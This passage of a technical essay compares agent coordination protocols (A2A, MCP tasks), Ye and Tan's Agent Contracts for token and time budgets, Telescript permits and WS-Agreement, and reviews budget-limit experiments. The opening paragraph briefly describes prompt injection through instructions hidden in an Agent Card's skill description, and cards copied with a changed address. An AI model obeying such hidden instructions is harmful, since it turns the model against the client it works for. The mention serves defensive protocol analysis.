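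Reading an unknown provider's card is risky because its text usually goes straight into the client's language model. An attacker can hide instructions in a skill description, or copy a trusted card and change only the address. A provider can sign its card digitally so that the client can check whether anyone has altered it since, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the provider.

### Sending the task

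The client hands over the work with an operation called SendMessage. A message consists of parts, each containing text, a file, a link or structured data. Here, one part might be the instruction to translate the manual into German and another the manual itself.

The translation agent chooses how to respond. For a quick request, it can reply with an ordinary message, which leaves nothing to track. For longer work, it creates a task, gives it an identifier and returns it to the client. A task is always in one of these states:

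| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | Yes |
| Working | The agent is processing it | Yes |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Yes, once the client replies |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a credential or an approval | Yes, once it has one |
| Completed | The agent has finished successfully | No |
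| Failed | The work ended with an error | No |
| Cancelled | The work stopped before completion | No |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | No |

The definitions also include an "unspecified" value for a task whose state is unknown.

By default, the client's call stays open until the task ends or needs something from the client. Ghumare warns that this often causes timeouts on long jobs and recommends asking the agent to return the task immediately. The client can then check on it at intervals, keep a separate connection open for live updates, or give the agent an address to notify.

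Suppose the translation agent does not know whether to translate the labels in the diagrams. It changes the task's state to "input required" and asks. The client answers with a new message that includes the task's identifier, and the agent resumes work.

If the agent also needs the manufacturer's glossary, which is in a protected database, it changes the task's state to "authorisation required". The client can then arrange access, negotiate or refuse. If the client is working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request up the chain. Credentials should go through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read them.

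The agent delivers its work as artifacts, such as a translated file, and can send them in pieces as it goes. These partial deliveries resemble the contract net's interim reports.

In A2A, the agent itself decides when a task is "completed", and the client has no step in which to accept or dispute the result. If the result is missing a chapter, the client cannot reopen the task, because sending a message to a finished task produces an error. The client has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one.

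### Leaving a task early

A client can ask the agent to cancel a running task. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent tries to stop the task but may not succeed. The request contains the task's identifier and has no field for a reason or for payment for work already done. Smith's termination message also lacked these fields, but the contractor had to obey it.

The agent has even more freedom to drop a task. Under the official definitions, it can reject a task at the start or later, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed". The documentation for the official Go library, pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), describes a rejected task more narrowly, as one the agent never started. Under A2A's specification, however, the official definitions take precedence where the two differ.

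The translation agent could therefore work for an hour, receive a better offer and reject the manual. In Sandholm and Lesser's terms, this is a contract with zero penalty for leaving. The agent may not even have made a commitment, because "submitted" only acknowledges a task and "working" only describes what the agent is doing. The two firms could separately agree that the agent will finish, but the A2A messages alone would not show whether they had.

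### Why the other agent is opaque

A2A treats the agent on the other side as opaque, which its specification lists as a guiding principle. The client sees the agent's card, its messages, the state of the task and the artifacts, but not its model, memory, tools or plan.

Opacity lets firms trade work without exposing their methods, much as Sandholm's dispatch centres traded deliveries without revealing their routes. It also lets agents built with different software work together, since no agent needs to understand how another operates. And it avoids FIPA's difficulty with private beliefs, because A2A defines a task's state without reference to what the agent believes or intends.

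The disadvantage is that the client cannot see how the work gets done. The translation agent might use ten times as many tokens as it needs, or pass the confidential manual to a subcontractor. A task has no field for the larger task it belongs to, so the client cannot follow the work down a chain of subcontracts either. A client that pays a fixed price may not care about the tokens, but one that pays for actual usage has to trust the agent's own count or find someone else to count them.

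### Adding terms through extensions

Agents can add to the core protocol by declaring extensions on their cards. Each entry has an identifier and can mark the extension as required. In its request, the client lists the extensions it wants to use, and the agent returns an error if a required one is missing.

An extension can define extra data to attach to messages, restrict the values allowed in existing fields, or add new operations. For example, a healthcare extension could require senders to encrypt any part that contains patient information. Extensions may not add fields to the core data structures, according to the A2A Protocol project's 2025 documentation. Additional terms therefore go into the free-form parts of a message. AP2's *A2A extension*, which handles payments, puts a customer's purchase instructions and their expiry time there.

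A translation extension could specify a price and a completion date in the same way. But it would help only when both the client and the agent had adopted it, and two firms with competing extensions would still have to agree on terms outside the protocol.

### A2A beside the contract net

| Step | Contract net (1980) | A2A 1.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | The manager announces the task to all nodes, some or one | The client reads the cards of agents it already knows how to find |
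| Checking suitability | Each node compares itself with the eligibility specification | The client compares the task with each card |
| Making an offer | Eligible idle nodes can bid on the task | No equivalent |
| Choosing | The manager ranks the bids | The client chooses by its own method |
| Handing over the task | The manager sends an award | The client sends a message |
| Refusing | Only a node that has not bid may refuse | The agent may reject the task at the start or later |
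| Following progress | Interim reports | State changes, questions and partial artifacts |
| Delivering | Final report | Artifacts and the "completed" state |
| Stopping early | The contractor must stop and end its subcontracts | The agent attempts to stop |

The core of A2A has no open announcement, no competing bids and no award. In Smith's protocol, the closest match to A2A's way of handing over a task is the directed award, which the chosen node may refuse.

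Unlike a bid, which responds to a particular task, an Agent Card is a standing advertisement for work in general. Smith's "node available" message was also an advertisement, but only idle nodes sent it, and it expired. The card has no field for whether the agent is free, what it would charge for this manual, or when it could finish. Marginal-cost pricing would be hard to fit into the card because the cost of one more task depends on the work the agent already has.

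When a client chooses an agent from cards, agents don't all have to read every announcement. Only the client's model has to read the cards, and it can reuse what it learns for later tasks. After the client chooses, a task that needs no further discussion can take a single request and response.

A client can still collect competing offers. It could ask ten translation agents for quotes and send the manual to the agent with the best offer. A2A would carry these messages, but it has no rules that make quotes binding or comparable. The client and the agents would have to agree on such rules themselves.

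### No field for price, deadline or budget

The official definitions for version 1.0 contain no field for a task's price, deadline or budget. The timestamp in a task's status records when the agent reported that status. Numerical limits in requests restrict how many past messages or tasks the agent returns, not what it may spend.

The client can write "by six o'clock, for at most two million tokens" in the text of its message, or put both limits in a free-form metadata field. A capable language model will probably interpret them correctly. But the protocol does not require the agent to read the metadata, accept the limits or report its token use, and an agent that ignores the limits can still mark the task as completed. Some critics regard this as a serious omission, while others think such terms belong elsewhere. A later section covers this dispute.

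### Tool calls and tasks in MCP

Suppose the translation agent uses MCP to look up the approved German term for "torque wrench". It sends a `tools/call` request containing the name of the glossary tool and the arguments, here the term and the language. The server that runs the tool returns the answer, which the agent normally waits for before continuing.

Waiting for a result works poorly for long jobs such as converting a video or moving a database, so MCP's developers introduced tasks as an experimental feature in November 2025. In the revision of 28 July 2026, they simplified the feature and moved it into an optional extension, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* explains.

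Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specifies an extension that lets a server respond to a request with a task instead of an ordinary result. A client that supports the extension declares this in each request, but the server alone decides which to return. If the server returns a task, the client checks on it and collects the result with `tasks/get`, answers the server's questions with `tasks/update`, and asks the server to stop with `tasks/cancel`.

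An MCP task can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. Unlike A2A, MCP has no state for a task that the server rejects. MCP also differs from A2A in what "completed" means. If the glossary tool runs but reports an error of its own, the task still counts as completed, because "failed" covers only protocol errors. A client that checks only the status could mistake an error message for a result.

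The server has to acknowledge a request to cancel, but it doesn't have to stop the work. This matters little for a free lookup, but if the tool's owner charges by the minute, the client could keep paying after it cancels.

Each task also has a field called `ttlMs`, for "time to live" in milliseconds, which gives how long after creation the task should remain usable. Once that time has passed, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. The server can also change the value while the task is running. In the 2025 version, the client included a time to live in its request, whereas now the server supplies it, but neither version commits the server to finishing the task within that time.

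### The same workflow on both protocols

For *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same system twice at the University of York, once on each protocol. The system turned a written description, such as one of a library's books and authors, into a formal model that other software could process.

A coordinating agent sent the description to a second agent, which used a language model to write the formal version. A third agent checked the syntax with an ordinary parser. If the syntax was valid, a fourth agent used a language model to check the formal version against the description. When either check failed, the coordinating agent sent the feedback to the writing agent for another attempt, up to a fixed number of attempts. In the MCP version, each agent was a server with a single tool, and calling the tool ran the agent.

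| Measure | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Types of coordination mechanism used | 4 | 10 |
| Steps in each handover between agents | 2 | 6 |

The A2A version needed about 51% more code than the MCP version. Its six steps were finding the agent, creating a task, sending the message, updating the state, delivering artifacts and finishing. The MCP version only opened a connection and called a tool.

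These figures compare only two programs, both written by one team, and the A2A version did slightly more. It tracked each task and reported progress in a standard form. In the MCP version, agents returned only their final results, and the coordinating agent sent log messages to its caller. Adding full task tracking to the MCP version would have required more code.

Predoaia and colleagues also judged A2A and MCP against seven requirements drawn from earlier surveys and discussions with companies. Both protocols met five: finding agents, messages with several parts, live or delayed updates, support for different programming languages, and access control. Neither fully met the sixth, monitoring, because they lack an identifier linking all the subtasks of a larger job.

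The only difference Predoaia and colleagues found was that A2A supported conversations in which an agent asks for clarification and MCP did not. They based this on the specifications, since none of the agents they built asked for clarification. They last consulted their sources on 25 July 2026, three days before the release of the revised MCP specification, which lets a server ask the client questions during a task. The experimental version from 2025 also let a server do this, but the client had to hold a connection open to answer. The difference is therefore smaller than the study suggests, at least for software that supports the extension.

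The study shows that MCP can be enough for a fixed workflow among known agents. It does not test how either protocol handles a choice between contractors, because the coordinating agent always called the same three. Predoaia and colleagues also described but did not build an alternative MCP design with shared mailboxes or task queues, where agents could pick up waiting work themselves. This is closer to an open announcement than anything in A2A's core, but the developer would have to program the rules for matching messages and managing conversations.

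### What Eon found missing

The data company Eon described its use of A2A in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a company's cloud systems, customers, support requests and calls. A central agent passes each question to a specialist agent. About twenty of the specialists run in the same service as the central agent, so an ordinary function call is enough to reach them.

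Three kinds of specialist agent had to run elsewhere. One held credentials that Buzz should not have, and another had a different release schedule. Customers might also want to connect their own agents, whose code Eon would never see. Eon could have written a custom interface for each of its own agents, but the customers' agents needed an interface that both sides already knew.

Eon found the Agent Card the most useful part of A2A. When an administrator enters an agent's address and login details, Buzz reads the card and turns the skills it lists into a description for the central agent's language model. The provider's own wording therefore determines when that agent gets work, which is convenient but rewards providers that exaggerate. Eon added a setting that prevents the central agent from choosing an agent but still lets users call it by name.

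A2A had no dedicated place for the identity of the person asking. That identity affects the answer, because teams may define a term such as "active customer" differently, and employees have different access rights. Eon put the user's identity inside the identifier that groups related messages, and the receiving agent extracted it. This worked because Eon controlled both agents. Under A2A version 1.0, clients should not supply their own identifier unless they know how the server will process it, so the method is unsuitable for a server the client doesn't know.

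The largest gap was provenance, the record of where an answer came from. If an agent reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, another person can't check the figure without knowing its source. Eon wrote an extension to carry this information.

Both gaps would also cause trouble in a contract between firms. A contractor that does not know whom the client represents cannot tell who owes it payment, and a manager that does not know where a result came from has little basis for disputing it. Eon's account is a single case, published by the foundation that hosts A2A. Eon would choose the protocol again. Eon was still using version 0.3, but version 1.0 also lacks dedicated fields for the asker's identity and an answer's provenance.

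### How widely A2A is used

A2A has broad corporate support. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that its supporters grew from over 50 organisations in April 2025 to over 150 a year later. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. About 22,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked the project by April 2026, and about 25,000 by August.

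An organisation can support a protocol without sending tasks over it. In August, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) described rapid adoption since version 1.0 but repeated the figure of over 150 organisations from an April announcement. Both announcements mention production use in industries such as finance and supply chains, though neither gives the number of active agents or completed tasks.

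The few signs of A2A's use are modest. In 2026 the public index of Go software listed only 15 packages that imported the official A2A library's core types. Real use must be higher, because that count leaves out companies' private code and the official libraries for five other languages. Still, the count is small for a protocol with such large backers.

One reason may be that version 1.0 was new and incompatible with older software. It renamed operations and task states, and programs written for version 0.3 needed a compatibility mode to read its messages. The official JavaScript library did not reach version 1.0 until 22 July 2026, four months after the specification.

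## Budgets and deadlines as terms of a contract

An A2A client can write a token limit and a completion time into its message, but the other agent may ignore them. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a formal contract that states such limits together with the task, so that ordinary code can enforce them. An Agent Contract settles how much an agent may consume and how long it may take, whereas the contract net settles which agent does the task.

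Ye and Tan open with a case from a technology-news site. Two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000, because the system had no budget limit and nobody was watching the cost. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of overruns from public reports about 21 software frameworks for agents. Khan went looking for overruns, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are.

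### The seven parts of an Agent Contract

Ye and Tan define a contract as a list of seven parts:

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$$

Suppose a client wants an agent to review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. Ye and Tan give the inputs and outputs for this job and typical values for the resource limits. The other entries in the table are illustrative.

| Part | Meaning | Terms for the code review |
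|---|---|---|
| I | Inputs | A repository name and a pull-request number above zero, from which the agent fetches the changed lines |
| O | Outputs | A summary, a list of problems and a verdict, with severity labels; at least 80% of problems correctly identified |
| S | Skills | Reading files and running tests |
| R | Resource limits | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work, $5 of outside costs |
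| T | Time | Starts at 14:00 and may last 30 minutes |
| Φ | Success criteria | Every changed file reviewed (weight 0.5), 80% quality threshold met (0.3), tests run (0.2); the conditions met must total at least 0.8 |
| Ψ | Termination conditions | A resource limit reached, time up, a cancellation or an unrecoverable error |

The contract separates inputs from resource limits because a one-line change can take a lot of reasoning to check. Each resource limit applies on its own, so the agent must stop at its fiftieth outside call even if it has used only 20,000 tokens. The list of skills is also a limit, so the agent may not merge the change into the program even if its login would allow it.

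In this example, a review that covers every file and meets the quality threshold scores 0.8, so it succeeds without any tests. If the weights add up to 1, a condition is compulsory only when its weight is greater than 1 minus the required total, which is 0.2 here. If the client lowered the required total to 0.7, an agent could succeed by reading every file and running the tests while missing half the problems. The 80% minimum in the outputs would not prevent this, because Ye and Tan's formal rule for fulfilment depends only on the success criteria.

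The quality threshold is also hard to measure. To know that the agent found 80% of the problems, the client has to know how many there are, and then it would hardly need the review. In practice, the client would have to rely on a second reviewer or on occasional test jobs with known faults.

### From draft to final state

The contract begins as drafted, which means that the client has set its terms but the agent has not started. It becomes active once the client activates it and the resources are available. The system then sets those resources aside and starts monitoring. An active contract can end in four ways:

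| What happens in the code review | Final state |
|---|---|
| At 14:20 the review meets the criteria, after 70,000 tokens | Fulfilled |
| At 14:20 the agent reaches 100,000 tokens without meeting the criteria | Violated |
| At 14:30 time runs out, after 60,000 tokens | Expired, or possibly violated |
| At 14:10 the client withdraws the pull request | Terminated |

Ye and Tan treat a missed deadline differently in their prose and in their table of transitions. In the prose, a contract is violated if the agent breaches a resource or time limit before meeting the success criteria, and expired if the contract exceeds its duration, so a late review would make the contract both violated and expired. In the table, only breaching a resource limit leads to a violation, so a late review makes the contract expired but not violated. The table must be the intended reading if, as Ye and Tan also say, every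 contract reaches exactly one final state. The difference would matter if two firms attached a penalty to a violation but not to an expiry.

The rules leave two other cases unclear. An unrecoverable error ends the contract, but none of the four final states covers it, since "terminated" means that someone outside cancelled the work. An agent that uses exactly its budget satisfies the resource limit as Ye and Tan define it, yet also triggers the transition to "violated". This hardly matters for tokens, but an agent with a limit of three rounds can use all three, fail to solve the problem, and be recorded as having violated its contract.

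A later version could easily correct these slips, but they show that formal notation alone does not make a contract unambiguous. Two firms that implemented the published text independently could record different outcomes for the same job.

### Programs that know their budget in advance

Ye and Tan say that an Agent Contract turns an agent into a contract algorithm, a term from research in the early 1990s on programs that trade the quality of an answer against the time it takes. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes contract algorithms from interruptible ones. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment and give the best answer it has so far. A contract algorithm must be given its running time at the start, and it plans its work so that an answer is ready by then. If someone stops it early, it may have no answer.

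A hill-climbing search is interruptible because it always holds a complete solution while trying to improve it. A program that picks its level of detail at the start, based on the time available, is a contract algorithm. Contract algorithms are less convenient to use but often easier to design. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, note that many useful AI techniques take this form.

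A contract algorithm can still serve a client that might interrupt at any time if the algorithm runs repeatedly with increasing time limits. In the standard schedule, which Bernstein and colleagues credit to Russell and Zilberstein (1991), the program runs for 1 minute, then 2, then 4, then 8, and keeps the answer from the last completed run.

The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run finishes. The runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes end after 15 minutes in total. A client that interrupts just before that gets the answer from the 4-minute run, although a program that had known the deadline could have used nearly all 15 minutes for a single run. The ratio is 15/4, or 3.75, and it approaches 4 as the runs get longer. Zilberstein and his co-authors proved that no schedule on a single processor can guarantee a better ratio than 4. With m processors working in parallel, Bernstein and colleagues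 showed that the best possible ratio is

$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

which gives 4 for one processor and about 2.6 for two, and approaches 1 as processors are added.

In the worst case, a program that doesn't know its deadline needs four times as long to guarantee the same quality. This is a good reason to state a budget at the start instead of cutting an agent off without warning.

The analogy with language-model agents is only partial, however. A contract algorithm needs its time limit in advance so that it can set its parameters to finish in time. A contract also gives a language-model agent its budget in advance, in the prompt, but the agent may not plan accordingly. Ye and Tan cite research showing that models often exceed a stated token budget when it is tight.

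Ye and Tan have the monitor report consumption to the agent while it works. The monitor can report a single figure, the share used of whichever limit is closest to running out. At 14:20, the review agent has used 67% of its time. If it has also used 80,000 of its 100,000 tokens, the figure is 80%, and under a simple rule, the agent could then stop exploring and write its summary. An agent that has a rough but complete report ready early also loses less if it is stopped suddenly, because it behaves more like an interruptible algorithm.

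### Dividing a budget among subcontractors

An agent that passes on parts of its task also has to pass on parts of its budget. Ye and Tan's conservation rule says that the budgets it gives to its subcontractors may not add up to more than its own. If B is the parent's budget for some resource and $b_j$ is the share of subcontractor j, then

$$\sum_j b_j \le B$$

The rule applies separately to tokens, calls and every other limited resource. If every agent follows it when subcontracting, the total cannot exceed the original budget, however many times the work is delegated.

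Ye and Tan describe three ways to set the shares. The parent can split the budget equally if it doesn't know how hard each part is, or in proportion to its estimates of difficulty. It can also ask the subcontractors what they need and cap their requests. The last two methods depend on forecasts of token use, which language-model agents make badly. Ye and Tan therefore recommend holding back a reserve, typically 10% to 15% of the budget, for coordination and unexpected needs.

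Suppose the review agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens and three subcontractors. It holds back 10% and gives 40,000 tokens to the agent that searches for bugs, 30,000 to the one that runs the tests, and 20,000 to the one that writes the summary.

When a subcontractor finishes, whatever it has not used goes back into a common pool with the reserve. Others can then draw on the pool:

| Event | Tokens in the pool |
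|---|---|
| Work begins | 10,000 |
| The bug search ends after using 28,000 of its 40,000 tokens | 22,000 |
| The test agent needs 38,000 tokens, so it gets 8,000 more | 14,000 |
| The summary agent ends after using 15,000 of its 20,000 tokens | 19,000 |

Together, the three agents have used 81,000 of the original 100,000 tokens, leaving 19,000. Without the pool, the test agent would have had to stop at 30,000 before finishing its work, even though the whole job was well within its budget.

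Pooling helps most when agents work one after another. If all three start together and the test agent runs out first, the bug search has not yet returned any unused budget, so only the original reserve of 10,000 is available.

The parent also has to count the tokens it uses itself. If it hands out all 100,000 tokens, it satisfies the conservation rule, but every token it uses to divide the work and read the results takes the total over the limit. The reserve is meant to cover these tokens, but reserves add up in a deep hierarchy. If each of three levels holds back 10%, only 73% of the original budget reaches the agents at the bottom.

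Time does not divide in the same way, because agents can work in parallel. Three agents can each take the full 30 minutes, and the review will still finish by 14:30. Their durations add up only if they work in sequence. The parent has to set each subcontract's deadline early enough to leave time to combine the results before its own deadline.

### Handing over a budget safely

A program can be designed to follow the conservation rule and still spend the same tokens twice, for instance if the parent gives 40,000 tokens to a subcontractor without reducing its own balance. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that prevents this by creating the subcontractor's allowance and deducting it from the parent's balance in a single step. If the parent has a limit on a resource, the library also won't create a subcontractor without one.

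An early version of the library mistakenly accepted negative amounts. A parent with 50,000 tokens could give a subcontractor −10,000 and end up with 60,000 itself. The two budgets still added up to 50,000, so the conservation rule held, but the parent could use more tokens than it had been given. The rule therefore limits token use only if no budget can be negative.

Khan extended the protection with a library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data. Once an agent's code has handed over a budget, the program will not compile if any later line tries to use that budget. Khan notes that this protects only the bookkeeping. The program still enforces the limit through ordinary arithmetic as it runs, and for a single agent, a four-line counter in Python enforced the limit equally well.

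### Why agents can exceed their budgets

The conservation rule limits the budgets that agents receive. Ye and Tan also state a stronger form, which limits the agents' total consumption to the parent's budget. The two forms differ because an agent can consume more than it was given.

The reason is that a system normally learns how many tokens a call to a language model has used only after the call ends. A monitor that works between calls can refuse to start another one, but it can't stop the one already running. Suppose the agent has a budget of b tokens and a single call can use up to m. The monitor allows a call as long as consumption is below b. At worst the agent has used b − 1 tokens when it starts its last call, and it ends with

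$$b - 1 + m$$

which is just under b + m. An agent with a budget of 40,000 that has used 39,000 and then makes a call of 17,000 tokens ends at 56,000. In one of Ye and Tan's own trials, an agent with a 40,000-token budget did reach 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

Because an agent rereads its accumulated context at every step, its largest calls tend to come when its budget is nearly gone.

If k agents each have their own budget, each can overshoot by almost m, so the reserve must cover k × m to guarantee the total. For the three subcontractors in the code review, a reserve of 10,000 tokens is enough only if no call uses more than about 3,300. If calls can reach 20,000 tokens, the three agents could use almost 150,000 between them, on budgets that add up to 90,000. To be certain of staying within 100,000, the parent would have to hold back 60,000 and share out only 40,000.

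This is the worst case, and it is unlikely that all three agents will make their largest possible call at the last moment. The parent can also keep a smaller reserve if its subcontractors work in sequence. When the bug search overshoots by 12,000 tokens, the parent can take them from the budgets of agents that have not yet started, so it needs a reserve only for the last overshoot. It can't do this with agents that run in parallel, because they have already received their budgets by then.

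Deadlines have the same weakness. Ye and Tan classify limits on duration as fully enforceable, but the monitor checks the clock only before each action. An action that starts at 14:29, before the deadline, and takes five minutes ends at 14:34, after the deadline. A timeout on the action itself can prevent this, but the system then loses whatever the action had produced.

### Checking a call before it starts

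Agents can avoid most of the overshoot with what model providers already offer. A call uses input tokens, which the agent's software can count or estimate before sending them, and output tokens, which most providers let the caller cap. Ye and Tan, however, treat the overshoot as a fundamental limitation that only providers could remove, for example by letting callers reserve tokens with a guaranteed upper limit.

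If the agent has used c tokens and the next input has a length of n, the software can set the output cap to

$$b - c - n$$

and refuse the call if the result is too small to be useful. An agent with 12,000 tokens left and an input of 9,000 may therefore receive an answer of at most 3,000. If the input is 13,000 tokens long, the agent has to shorten its context or stop. Sikaroudi's library caps the output at the number of tokens remaining. If the budget counts input tokens as well, the software must also subtract the input, because otherwise the agent can still overshoot by the whole length of the input.

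A cap can stop an answer in the middle of a sentence or a line of code, and the result may be useless. It makes sense to set a minimum below which the agent doesn't start a call, and to keep enough tokens for a final report.

The length of the input is also not always known exactly, because each model divides text into tokens differently. Khan compared several methods of estimating a call's cost in advance. The simplest, based on the length of the text in bytes, set aside about six times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. The software returns the excess after each call, but when the budget is nearly spent, so high an estimate will block calls that the remaining money would have covered. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought the estimate close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call.

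When several agents share a budget, the check must also set the tokens aside. Suppose two agents share a balance of 10,000 tokens, and each is about to make a call that needs 8,000. If both check the balance before either has used any tokens, both calls pass and together they use 16,000. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, separates a preflight check, which only tests whether a call would fit, from a reservation, which takes the maximum out of the balance before the call begins and corrects the balance afterwards to match actual use. If the system can't find out what a call used, it deducts the maximum. It also counts every call against the limits of the agent's parent, the parent's parent and so on up to the top, so a limit at any level can stop the work.

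Khan tested this kind of race with agents that drew on a shared budget. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when the program did not lock the balance during the check, and never when it did.

Many current models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it. Khan excludes these models from the guarantee, saying that the output cap does not limit this reasoning. That depends on how each provider defines the cap, so a developer has to check for the model in use. Some providers offer a separate setting for the amount of reasoning. Every method also relies on the provider to report token use truthfully.

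### Telescript's permits

Limits of this kind are older than language models. In the 1990s the company General Magic built Telescript, a system for mobile agents, which are programs that move from one computer to another while they run. A user's agent might travel to a ticket seller's computer, choose seats, go to a florist's computer and then return home. The owners of those computers needed protection against strangers' programs.

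In the system described in *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996), every agent carried a permit. The permit could allow or forbid particular instructions, such as the one that creates further agents. It could also set a maximum lifetime in seconds, a maximum size in bytes and a maximum amount of computation, called the agent's allowance. An agent could not carry out a forbidden instruction, and the system destroyed any agent that exceeded a numerical limit.

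Agents could also pay for services, up to their limits. *Info on Telescript*, a post from 1994, gives the example of a computer charging an agent 30 "Teleclicks" for access to a resource. It also calls permits crucial for preventing agents from crashing the system by making too many copies of themselves.

Telescript already had a form of the conservation rule. An agent could give the agents it created only the powers it had itself, and it had to share its allowance with them. It could also impose a stricter temporary permit on itself. If it exceeded the temporary permit, the system notified the agent instead of destroying it, so it could try to recover from its programming errors.

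Telescript subjected an agent to three permits at once, from its owner, the place it was visiting and the operator of the surrounding network, whereas Ye and Tan's Agent Contract contains a single set of limits. A Telescript agent could use a resource only as far as all three permits allowed. An agent whose owner allowed 600 seconds would have only 120 at a place that allowed 120. When it left, it would regain the rights that the place had withheld. A single set of limits leaves out a common need, because a firm that does work for others will usually want its own cap on what the job consumes.

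Enforcement was also easier in Telescript. The computer an agent was visiting ran the agent's program itself, one instruction at a time, so it could stop the agent after any instruction. A language-model agent's most expensive step, by contrast, is a call that runs on a provider's machines, and the software enforcing the budget can detect only when the call starts and ends.

### Guarantees between firms

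Permits and Agent Contracts limit what an agent consumes, but a client that pays another firm also wants a guaranteed minimum in return. WS-Agreement, a standard for agreements between the users and providers of computing services, was meant to provide that guarantee. Andrieux, Czajkowski and colleagues (2005) drafted it in *Web Services Agreement Specification (WS-Agreement)* for the Global Grid Forum, which set standards for sharing computers between organisations. The finished standard appeared in May 2007, according to OGF's *Web Services Agreement Specification (WS-Agreement) Errata Update* (2011).

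Andrieux and colleagues observed that a provider can't advertise a guarantee as a fixed property of its service, because whether it can keep the guarantee depends on how busy it is at the time. The two sides therefore need to agree on the guarantee each time. An A2A Agent Card has the same limitation, because it also describes a service in advance.

A WS-Agreement names the parties, describes the service and lists any guarantees. Each guarantee states who must meet it, which services it covers, what must be achieved and under what condition. For the code review, the provider might guarantee a finished report by 14:30 if the client grants access to the repository by 14:00. The client can make guarantees too, such as delivering an input file on time.

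A guarantee can also carry a penalty for missing the target or a reward for meeting it. The penalty or reward has an amount, a unit such as dollars, and a period or number of requests over which the parties assess it. Andrieux and colleagues note that a penalty compensates the client and also shows the provider how much the target matters, so that a provider short of capacity can decide which jobs to delay.

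The parties reach an agreement in a single exchange. One sends a binding offer, usually based on a template that the other has published, and the other accepts or rejects it. There are no counteroffers, because the design leaves negotiation to other protocols.

WS-Agreement also avoids the confusion that Ye and Tan's states create over missed deadlines. It records the state of the agreement as a whole separately from the state of each guarantee, which can be fulfilled, violated or not yet determined. If the code review arrives late but within its token limit, the guarantee on time is violated and the one on tokens is fulfilled.

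Andrieux and colleagues did not specify how to measure whether a provider has kept its guarantees, saying that this depended too much on the application. A deadline is usually easy to check, since the client can see when the review arrives. A token budget is harder to check, because the client of an opaque agent sees only what the contractor reports.

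## What budget limits did in experiments

Ye and Tan tested Agent Contracts in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models. In three, they compared agents under a contract with agents that had looser limits or none. In the other, they compared three contracts.

### Writing and reviewing code

In the largest experiment, one agent wrote a Python program, and a second agent ran it on test cases and either approved it or asked for a revision. The pair attempted each of 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without.

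| | With a contract | Without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 50,000 | None |
| Rounds allowed | 3 | 6 |
| Prompts mention the budget and its use so far | Yes | No |
| Average tokens per problem | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Average calls to the model | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 37 (52.9%) | 42 (60.0%) |

The agents used 90% fewer tokens with a contract, but they solved five fewer problems. Ye and Tan report that the difference in success is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but this doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. Working back from the p-value, the results are compatible with the contract lowering the success rate by up to about 16 percentage points or raising it by up to about 2.

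Counting failed attempts, agents used about 6,500 tokens per problem solved with a contract and 57,700 without one. For most purposes, the contract is the better choice. But the agents without one solved five more problems using 2.18 million more tokens in total, or about 436,000 for each extra solution. A company might still accept that for a program it badly needs.

The 50,000-token cap can't have stopped any of these runs. The average run under a contract used only 7% of it, and Ye and Tan report a variance of 10.1 million. A single run of 50,000 tokens among the 70 would have raised the variance to at least 30 million. The cap could have influenced the agents only through the prompts that mentioned it.

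The limit on rounds probably saved more tokens. The contract also allowed only six model calls, about two rounds at the rate of the agents without a contract. But fewer calls don't explain the whole saving, because the average call also shrank from about 3,800 tokens to 770. Later rounds use the most tokens, so cutting them lowers the average. The prompts may also have encouraged shorter answers.

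Ye and Tan changed all of these things at once, so their results can't separate the effects. A version with three rounds, the ordinary prompts and no token budget would have shown how much a simple limit on rounds achieves. This matters because, by their count, all eight agent frameworks they compared already offer such a limit.

Token use without a contract also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens, twice the average. A few runs that used far more tokens than the rest must account for much of that average, so the saving on a typical problem was probably smaller than 90%. Preventing such runs is a better reason for limits than the average saving.

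### Sharing a budget among three agents

In the research pipeline, Ye and Tan had three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a reporter) work in turn on 50 topics. Under a contract, a coordinating program divided up to 100,000 tokens among them and limited their use of some tools. The researcher, for example, could make at most six web searches.

Ye and Tan report zero violations of the conservation rule in the 50 trials. This count covers the budgets that the program allocated, and the program checks their sum before allocating them. A violation would have revealed a bug in the software, so the zero count is not evidence of how the agents behaved. In one of these trials, an agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000, as described earlier, although the pipeline as a whole may still have stayed within its total. Ye and Tan count that trial as a success for enforcement because the monitor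 did halt the agent.

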